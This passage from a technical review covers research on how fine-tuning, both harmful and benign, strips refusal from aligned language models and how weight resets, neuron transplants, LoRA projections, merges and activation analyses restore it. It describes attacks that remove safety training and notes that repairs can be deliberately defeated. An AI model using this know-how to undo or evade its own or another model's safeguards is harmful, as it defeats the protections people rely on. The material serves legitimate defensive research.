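Twenty rounds at 0.2% can reset at most 4% of the weights. On one task, the researchers also tried 0.1% per round, which limits the total to 2%. The harmful rate still fell to between 0.7% and 7.0%.

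Refusal returned even though all the reset weights were in the first two-thirds of the network and the last third kept its fine-tuned values. This fits Lee and colleagues' patching experiments, in which the fine-tuned upper layers could still produce a refusal if they received a normal hidden state from the layers below. Comparing hidden states at an earlier layer, which confined the resets to fewer layers, worked less well.

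After the resets, some Gemma and Mistral models gave harmful responses less often than they had before fine-tuning, so the resets may have done more than undo damage. In all five models, the average hidden state for ordinary prompts also became more similar to the one for harmful prompts than it had been in the aligned model. In Gemma, the similarity rose from 0.83 to 0.91. Part of the restored refusal may therefore be general caution.

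Yang, Tao and colleagues don't report what happens when they reset an equal number of random weights. Their results show that a few percent of the weights can be enough, but not how much the choice of weights matters.

### Transplanting neurons

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NLSR*, do include a random control. They aligned Llama-3-8B with LoRA and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 task examples, usually with 5% harmful ones among them. Instead of the plain aligned weights, they restore from a strengthened reference model:

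W_reference = W_A + 0.9 (W_A − W_SFT)

W_SFT is a version of the model that had only supervised fine-tuning, so the reference goes further in the direction of preference training. Perin and colleagues similarly extended the whole alignment update.

The method identifies safety-critical weights, which the paper calls neurons, with a procedure close to Wei and colleagues' ActSVD. It keeps the leading output directions of each LoRA matrix on safe answers and selects the 20% of positions with the largest values in the resulting matrix. It then uses cosine similarity to compare the selected weights in each layer with the same weights in the reference model. The less similar a layer is, the more likely the method is to repair it, and on average it leaves at least half of the layers unchanged. In the layers it repairs, it replaces the selected weights with the reference model's values and keeps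 the fine-tuned values of the rest.

With a film-review task, the results depended strongly on which weights they transplanted.

| Weights transplanted | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 94.8% |
| Random | 46.1% | 95.8% |
| Chosen by Wanda | 31.4% | 95.8% |
| Chosen by SNIP | 30.1% | 96.0% |
| Chosen by NLSR's method | 20.4% | 96.2% |

Transplanting randomly chosen weights lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 10 points, while transplanting the best selection lowered it by 36, so the choice of weights clearly mattered. Making the safety weights stronger than they had been in the aligned model before transplanting them also helped. In a separate comparison, transplants from the unstrengthened model lowered the rate from 55.7% to 44.4% on a news task and from 53.2% to 41.5% on mathematics. Transplants from the strengthened model lowered it to 29.9% and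 25.1%, so strengthening accounted for more than half of the improvement.

Yi and colleagues found that the number of damaged layers depended on how they had aligned the model. At one similarity cutoff, a model aligned with the preference-training method ORPO had less than a fifth as many damaged layers as one aligned with KTO, another such method. Wanda, SNIP and Yi and colleagues' own method identified nearly the same damaged layers, and more than 60% of the weights they selected in each layer overlapped. However, Yi and colleagues did not exclude weights also needed for ordinary answers, and in Li, Su and colleagues' tests those weights accounted for much of the agreement between selections.

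Cosine similarity can also miss reversion because it ignores length. A LoRA update of zero leaves the base model unchanged, so fine-tuning that only shrank the safety adapter's update would move the model back toward its base weights without changing the similarity. A low similarity could come from a change perpendicular to the original update or from reversion in only some of the weights.

### Methods that compare aligned and unaligned models

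Some repair methods use the base model to decide what to remove, which makes them look like tests of reversion. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the alignment update Δ_A in each matrix, which they call V. They then compute

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

and measure the cosine similarity between the fine-tuning update Δ_F and CΔ_F. Where the similarity is below a threshold, they replace Δ_F with CΔ_F, which mostly keeps the part of the update in alignment's strongest output directions. They found the best balance between safety and usefulness when they did this in about 11% of the layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% of those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After training on 100 harmful examples, the repaired Llama 2 model scored 1.06 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

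Like the overlap measures described earlier, this similarity does not depend on the update's sign. An update that reversed alignment would lie entirely in alignment's directions, which C preserves best. If Safe LoRA works by filtering directions, the damage it repairs must therefore be something other than a plain reversal.

But C also shrinks the update, and another result from Hsu and colleagues suggests that this shrinking accounts for much of the repair's effect. They repeated the repair with a harmfully fine-tuned model in place of the base model and got almost identical scores. In that version V lies along a harmful update, so a filter that keeps V's directions should keep the damage.

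In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) use the same similarity test to find layers to repair. In those layers, they average the fine-tuned LoRA update with one from a model they trained separately on safe answers. They merged 28 to 34 LoRA layers, depending on the model.

They compared this with merging the whole fine-tuned model with the aligned one. In its simplest form, such a merge, or interpolation, computes

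W = W_A + c Δ_F, with c between 0 and 1

Like weight averaging during training, this shrinks every change equally, so even when it works, we can't tell which change caused the damage. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on one set of harmful prompts and then accuracy on grade-school math, the task the models were fine-tuned on.

| Model | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Whole-model merge | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
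|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% / 22.7% | 27.8% / 27.4% | 9.5% / 25.9% | 10.2% / 26.2% | 7.5% / 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% / 73.8% | 28.3% / 78.2% | 13.5% / 77.1% | 15.1% / 77.9% | 8.8% / 78.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% / 58.4% | 25.3% / 70.1% | 17.4% / 69.3% | 22.3% / 74.4% | 8.2% / 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% / 54.6% | 22.1% / 77.0% | 17.7% / 65.7% | 19.4% / 78.1% | 10.1% / 78.4% |

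The whole-model merge left fewer unsafe answers than Safe LoRA in all four models, but it lowered accuracy more, especially in Qwen2.5. SafeMERGE did best overall. In three of the models it also left fewer unsafe answers than the original aligned model gave, so it must have both restored the lost safety and added more from the extra training.

Djuhera and colleagues also tested choosing layers by the size of the change instead of its direction. With this method, the Llama 3.1 model gave 17.4% unsafe answers and its accuracy fell to 42.1%. Its accuracy was 73.8% before any mathematics training, so the merge must have damaged more than the new skill. The comparison favors choosing by direction, but it doesn't show that the loss of safety came from changes in the chosen layers.

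### Selection against uniform shrinkage

A fairer test compares a selective repair with one that shrinks the whole update by the same amount. Lee and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B after harmful fine-tuning, using their own version of the Safe LoRA projection. Applying it to every adapted matrix shortened the updates to between 8% and 17% of their original length. For the control, they scaled each matrix's original update to its projected length without changing its direction.

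| Matrices that fine-tuning changed | Refusal after projection | Refusal after equal shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLPs | 0.88–0.96 | 0.48–0.78 |
| Attention only | 0.80–0.94 | 0.28–0.70 |

Refusal was at 0.00 before either repair, so shrinking the updates accounts for much of the recovery, but the choice of directions adds to it. In the table, less than a fifth of a harmful update's length was often enough to keep refusal well below its original level of 0.92 to 0.96.

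Repairing only the least similar matrices was much less effective here than in Hsu and colleagues' experiments. At a threshold that left between 28% and 79% of the update's length, refusal stayed between 0.00 and 0.04. In these models, the damage doesn't seem confined to a few matrices that stand out from the alignment update.

### Removing the largest directions

Lee and colleagues made a more selective repair without using the alignment update. They applied SVD to each matrix's fine-tuning update and subtracted its two largest singular directions. In models that had been briefly fine-tuned on attention weights alone, this restored refusal to between 0.76 and 1.00 for Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Removing only the largest direction was often enough in Tulu, OLMo and Qwen, but in Llama refusal then ranged from 0.04 to 0.98. Removing two random directions never raised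 refusal above 0.26.

The random control removes much less of the update, so on its own it doesn't show that the top directions are special. Shrinking the whole update gives a more convincing comparison. In the Llama runs with 100 harmful examples, the top two directions held about 69% of the update's squared length, so removing them left 31% of the squared length, or about 56% of the length (√0.31 ≈ 0.56). That repaired refusal better than shrinking the whole update to 17% of its length or less, so the damage in these short runs was concentrated in the largest directions.

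The repair became less effective when fine-tuning changed more of the model or lasted longer. On one set of prompts, the repaired Llama model refused 0.99 times as often as the aligned model after short fine-tuning of attention alone. The ratio fell to 0.74 when fine-tuning also changed the MLPs, and to 0.35 when it lasted longer as well. The update had not become more evenly spread, since its top two directions held about 60% of its squared length in the longest runs, compared with 50% in the shortest. But the whole update had grown, and the part outside those two directions was about three times as long as in the shortest runs, which was apparently enough to suppress refusal in most cases. Someone who knows about this repair can also deliberately defeat it.

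The largest directions also hold some of what the model learned about its task. In nine Llama models trained on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, Lee and colleagues removed the fewest directions needed to restore refusal. On average, the models kept 98% of their improvement in predicting reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement in how closely the answers they generated matched those references.

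### Sparse and spread-out damage

Resetting at most 4% of the weights, or removing two directions per matrix, can be enough to restore refusal even when the damage is widespread, because refusal can depend on a threshold. Suppose 100 weights contribute equally to a total of 2, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 0. Fine-tuning lowers each contribution by 0.03, which brings the total to −1. Resetting any 34 of the weights raises it to 0.02 and restores refusal, although all 100 had changed by the same amount. If some weights have more influence than others, choosing them by gradient restores refusal with even fewer resets. The number of weights reset is therefore the size of one sufficient repair, and the damage may extend much further.

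Damage can also be confined to a few singular directions yet spread across many weights and layers. Subtracting a single singular direction changes nearly every weight in a matrix, and Lee and colleagues subtracted two directions from every matrix that fine-tuning had adapted, at every depth. Their short runs therefore show that the damage lies in few directions, but not that it lies in few weights or layers. The small number of directions is partly due to LoRA, because the rank-16 updates they used had only 16 directions per matrix.

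A repair can also restore safety without reversing the weight changes that weakened it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that writes the aligned model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights without resetting them. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a repaired Qwen2.5 model whose losses closely tracked the aligned model's on harmful examples (correlation 0.996) but much less so on ordinary ones (0.46).

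These results are consistent with the failures of freezing, because no further training follows the reset to counteract it. The weights that restore refusal when reset in a finished model are where that particular damage is easiest to repair. If a developer froze them and ran the same training again, the damage could occur in other weights.

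## Activation tests of what the fine-tuned model still computes

Resetting a few percent of the weights can restore refusal only if the rest of the network still performs most of the computation that refusal requires. Activation tests examine this computation directly by comparing the hidden states of the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same requests. They rarely show whether the processing has returned to that of the base model, because most studies compare the fine-tuned model only with the aligned one.

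### What alignment changes inside a model

Two studies from 2024 suggested that alignment mostly leaves a model's existing computations in place and bypasses them. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small base model, write less toxic text. They had already found MLP neurons whose output weights make insults and swear words more probable. Training lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed those neurons. Every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pretrained version.

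Alignment training left the toxic neurons' weights close to their pretrained values but made the neurons less active. Tiny changes across many layers together shifted the hidden state away from the inputs that activate these neurons. When the researchers made the neurons active again, the toxic text came back. Later fine-tuning therefore had little to restore in the neurons' own weights, but it could still remove the alignment by canceling the shift, and many different weight changes would do that.

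Jain and colleagues studied safety training in small models trained on an artificial language. Whether an instruction was safe depended on the combination of its task and object, as with "design" and "cycle" or "design" and "bomb". Safety training made small changes to the MLP weights that pushed unsafe inputs into the weights' null space, the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero. Safe and unsafe inputs then formed separate clusters in the hidden states. The researchers found similar clustering when they compared Llama base and chat models.

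Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusal, produced activations closer to those of safe inputs, so the model processed them as if they were safe. Fine-tuning could in principle also shift the activations of ordinary harmful requests toward the safe cluster without undoing the MLP changes.

Later researchers often measure such shifts along a refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues calculated this direction by subtracting a chat model's average hidden state on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing it from the activations largely disabled refusal, and adding it made models refuse harmless instructions. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) points out that base models also refuse some harmful instructions, so researchers can calculate a refusal direction for them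 too. Finding one in a fine-tuned model therefore doesn't show that its alignment survived.

### Whether the model still recognizes harmful requests

The same problem affects tests with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. Lee, Lee and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in six aligned models, then applied the probes unchanged to the same models after harmful fine-tuning. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

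After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the probe's AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995 across 72 measurements. In 67 of them, the probe did better than a classifier based only on which words the prompt contained. The models had almost entirely stopped refusing, but the probe could still use their hidden states to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

Separability can't show whether alignment survived inside the model, because a model that had lost every effect of alignment would still pass this test. Three base models that had never been through alignment separated the same prompts almost as well as the aligned models built on them, with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 compared with 0.946 to 0.976.

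The probe's threshold was much less stable than its ranking. Suppose harmful prompts score about 3 and harmless ones about −3, and the probe labels anything above 0 harmful. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, so the AUROC stays at 1, but the probe now labels every prompt harmless. In 49 of the 72 measurements, the original threshold classified at most 60% of prompts correctly.

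Cao and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on their 138 benign fine-tunes. They read the hidden state at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer, which is part of the chat formatting between the request and the reply. At each position, they divided the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests by the spread of the scores, then divided the result by the aligned model's. A value of 1 means that fine-tuning left the separation unchanged.

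The table gives medians for the models in which harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points ("weakened") and for the rest ("kept").

| What the researchers measured | End of request, weakened | End of request, kept | Before answer, weakened | Before answer, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, original probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, probe retrained on each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
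| Harmfulness, requests from other collections | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Length of the request (control) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the original probe worked as well as before, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, activations for harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while those for harmless requests had stayed in place. The shift was largest for the harmful requests a model complied with. On a scale from 0 (the aligned model's average for harmless requests) to 1 (its average for harmful ones), these were at 0.95 at the end of the request but 0.39 just before the answer, compared with 0.62 just before the answer for requests the model still refused.

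Benign fine-tuning therefore seems to leave recognition of harm mostly intact but weaken its influence on the answer. In the control, information about length also faded at the position before the answer, so fine-tuning disturbs that position in general. But harmfulness tracked refusal much more closely than length did. For each of the eight starting models, every fine-tune that weakened refusal had lost more of the harmfulness separation there than any fine-tune that didn't. Cao and colleagues don't claim that this loss causes the weaker refusal, since a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

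The results also don't show which weights changed, or whether harmful requests moved toward their positions in the base model, because the comparison includes no base models. In a check on 46 of the models, the separation before the answer fell to 0.37 in the MLP outputs and 0.48 in the attention outputs. But in 40 of those models, fine-tuning had changed only attention weights, so the MLP outputs changed because their inputs did.

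### Refusal and compliance in the last layers

Guo and colleagues studied how chat models process a harmful request to produce the first word of an answer. They used the released chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, along with versions they had given extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned every model on 100 benign examples from Alpaca.

| Starting model | ASR before | ASR, full fine-tuning | ASR, LoRA |
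|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% |

Guo and colleagues stress that general ability fell much less than refusal. This is clear for Qwen, whose accuracy on a broad four-choice knowledge test fell from 74% to 71% in the version with 256 safety examples. It is less clear for the matching Llama model, which fell from 66% to 52% and so lost about a third of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing.

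These results also show that behavior can be misleading evidence of reversion. Extra safety training on 10,000 examples raised the share of harmful StrongREJECT requests that Llama handled safely from 45% to 90%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 47%, as if it had almost exactly undone the extra training. But on the test in the table, the ASR rose to 59.6%, far above the 6.2% measured before the extra training.

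To follow the answer as it forms, the researchers used the logit lens. It takes the hidden state after each layer and applies the model's final output step to it, as if that layer were the last. This gives a score for every possible next token. For each layer, they calculated a margin:

margin = (highest score among refusal tokens) − (highest score among compliance tokens)

In the aligned Llama model, the refusal score rose through the late layers and overtook the compliance score. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so refusal never overtook it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal survives but compliance overrides it. However, the output probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them. A rising refusal score is therefore weak evidence on its own that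 the model still computes a refusal.

They then used activation patching. They took the aligned model's hidden state at the position where the answer begins and copied it into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. They report how much of the lost margin each patch restored:

effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (aligned margin − fine-tuned margin)

The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the last layer. A patch there would have almost this effect whichever layer was damaged, because only the final output step comes after it and the patched model receives the aligned model's finished result. The 96.9% is therefore weak evidence for Guo and colleagues' claim that the last layer is the main cause of the change, though it does show that changes to the output step did little of the damage. Copying the fine-tuned model's last-layer state into the aligned model had the opposite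 effect and made the margin negative.

### How easily refusal comes back

Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered the ASR, without any change to the weights, from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000.

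Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model still has the internal representations needed for safety. That is probably right, but those representations could come from pretraining. A base model might also continue "I'm sorry" with a refusal and learn to refuse from a few dozen examples. The experiments don't include a base model, so they can't determine whether the representations came from pretraining or alignment.

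### Flat curvature and fragile refusal

Like Springer and colleagues, Guo and colleagues attribute the fragility of refusal to the curvature of the loss, but their measurements don't fully fit that theory. They estimated Fisher information separately for refusals and for correct answers to science questions. For each block of weights, they used the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sensitive direction.

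The result partly agrees with the theory that refusal is fragile because alignment sits in sharply curved directions. Curvature was more concentrated for refusals, with the top direction holding 49% of the total over the 64 largest, compared with 27% for the science questions. But the theory also predicts sharp curvature for refusals in the aligned model, and extra safety training lowered their largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. By the quadratic formula, this should make the same weight change about a hundred times less damaging, yet 100 benign examples were still enough to break refusal.

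Much of the flattening may come from the curvature measurement, which used the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal. This gradient shrinks as the refusal becomes more probable. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's score is 1 − p. If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.95, the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and its square falls a hundredfold. The refusals used for the measurement came from the dataset for the extra safety training, so the model had probably learned to assign them high probability.

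Springer and colleagues instead define the curvature by averaging over the model's own answers. In a choice between two tokens, this curvature is p(1 − p), which falls only about fivefold in the same example, so the two sets of measurements conflict less than they appear to.

After benign fine-tuning, curvature for refusals in the last layer's MLP output matrix rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for the science questions. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign that the last step toward refusal has become fragile. Some increase would follow automatically because refusals had become less probable, but this can't fully explain the rise, since curvature kept falling in the middle layers. However, the increase appeared after the model had already lost refusal, so it can't explain why the aligned model, which had much lower curvature, was vulnerable.

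### Middle layers and last layers

Guo and colleagues place the damage in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, while Lee, Lee and colleagues restored refusal in the same model by patching around the middle. The results differ partly because the two groups used different criteria when patching. Lee, Lee and colleagues' transition depth requires only half the effect of a last-layer patch, while Guo and colleagues looked for the largest effect, which is nearly always at the last layer.

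The two groups also replaced different amounts of information. Guo and colleagues patched only the position where the answer begins, so the layers above the patch could still attend to fine-tuned hidden states from the rest of the prompt. In Lee, Lee and colleagues' experiment, the upper layers received only aligned states, so a patch at layer 15 should have a larger effect. Lee, Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned on harmful rather than benign data.

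Recognizing harm and producing a refusal may also happen in different places. Cao and colleagues' probes suggest that the model represents the request as harmful by the end of the request, that this information then influences the position where the answer begins, and that later layers turn it into a first word. At that position, models that had lost refusal began to differ from those that had kept it between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, and the gap was largest in the last third. The result of a test will therefore be the middle or the end of the network, depending on whether it measures where the difference starts or where it is largest.

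Refusal seems to depend on every part of this path. When Lee, Lee and colleagues removed the refusal direction from only the last layer of aligned models, the models stopped refusing. Fine-tuning could therefore interrupt the path at many points, which would help explain why the damage moved to later layers when the researchers froze the earlier ones.

### Movement away from the refusal directions

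Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked how far fine-tuning moves hidden states away from the directions that carry refusal. They found several such directions in an aligned Llama-3.1-8B model and call the region these span a refusal cone. Their alignment measure is a cosine similarity, which works out to

alignment = ‖P h‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the hidden state on a harmful prompt and P is the projection onto the refusal directions. It is the share of the hidden state's length that lies along those directions. They also measured drift, which is how far the refusal directions rotate when researchers calculate them again in the fine-tuned model. A third measure, interference, is the share of the training signal's push on the hidden state that lies along the original refusal directions.

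| Checkpoint | Alignment | Length along refusal directions | Drift | Interference | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

The rising interference resembles Springer and colleagues' prediction that training turns toward sensitive directions as it continues, although here the directions are in the activations. Asif and Amiri compared five layers, from layer 8 to layer 24, and found the largest changes at layer 16. This fits the patching results that point to the middle of the network, but Asif and Amiri didn't measure the last seven layers.

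An alignment of 0.91 means that the four refusal directions in the cone analysis hold 83% of the hidden state's squared length (0.91² ≈ 0.83), even though the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions. Directions that hold so much of the state probably carry a lot besides refusal.

To test whether the movement matters, Asif and Amiri added a penalty on changes along the refusal directions. With the penalty, the final alignment was 0.84 instead of 0.63, and the attack success rate was 12% instead of 41%. This suggests the movement contributes to the damage, though the penalty covers most of the hidden state and so also limits what training can change in general. Restoring a single refusal direction may not repair much. When Lee, Lee and colleagues wrote the aligned model's refusal direction back into the damaged layers of Llama-3.1-8B, little refusal returned.

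Asif and Amiri measured only how far the hidden states had moved from their positions in the aligned model, not whether they had moved toward the base model.

The original weights may not have changed at all. The final values in the table match those Asif and Amiri report for representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes every original weight and trains small added modules that edit the hidden states. The reversion fraction in such a run is exactly 0 on all the safety-critical weights, yet the model still loses much of its tendency to refuse.

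### Movement back toward an earlier phase of training

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, by Poppi and Lukas, provides the strongest evidence for reversion because it measures a direction that leads back toward the model's state before alignment. They propose that a large early phase of training sets a model's dominant patterns of behavior, and that alignment moves the model only a short distance from them. Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, would then tend to pull the model back.

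These dominant patterns can't be observed directly, so a reference called a witness represents the early phase. The reversion direction points from the later model back toward the witness in activation space. The model was then fine-tuned, and the drift in its activations was compared with this direction using cosine similarity. A value of 1 would mean that the activations were moving straight back toward the witness.

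The similarity was 0.429 after the first update, 0.647 by step 20 and 0.648 at step 100. In all 24 measurements, it exceeded 99% of values for random directions. That test is fairly easy to pass, because activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and two unrelated changes can both follow the directions of high variation. But the similarity is large, and unlike the overlap measures for weights, it has a sign.

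When Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along the reversion direction, the final similarity fell from 0.648 to −0.211, and harmfulness fell from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss of performance on the new task. Movement along this direction therefore seems to cause some of the damage. But blocking any direction in which a model moves far could also help by reducing its total movement, so the fairest comparison would be to block an equally large part of the drift in another direction. Poppi and Lukas don't claim that the reversion direction is the only one that matters for safety.

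Even here, reversion was only part of the change. A similarity of 0.647 means that about 42% of the drift's squared length lay along the reversion direction (0.647² ≈ 0.42), and the rest was perpendicular to it. The similarity doesn't measure how far back the model moved, which also depends on the length of the drift.

Activations can also return to their earlier values when the weights do not. In the earlier two-weight example, the sum of s and r can represent an activation. It was 0 in the base model and 2 in the aligned one, because alignment had raised s. If fine-tuning lowers r to −2 and leaves s unchanged, the activation returns to 0, its base value. But s, the safety-critical weight, is still at its aligned value, and r is further from its base value than before.
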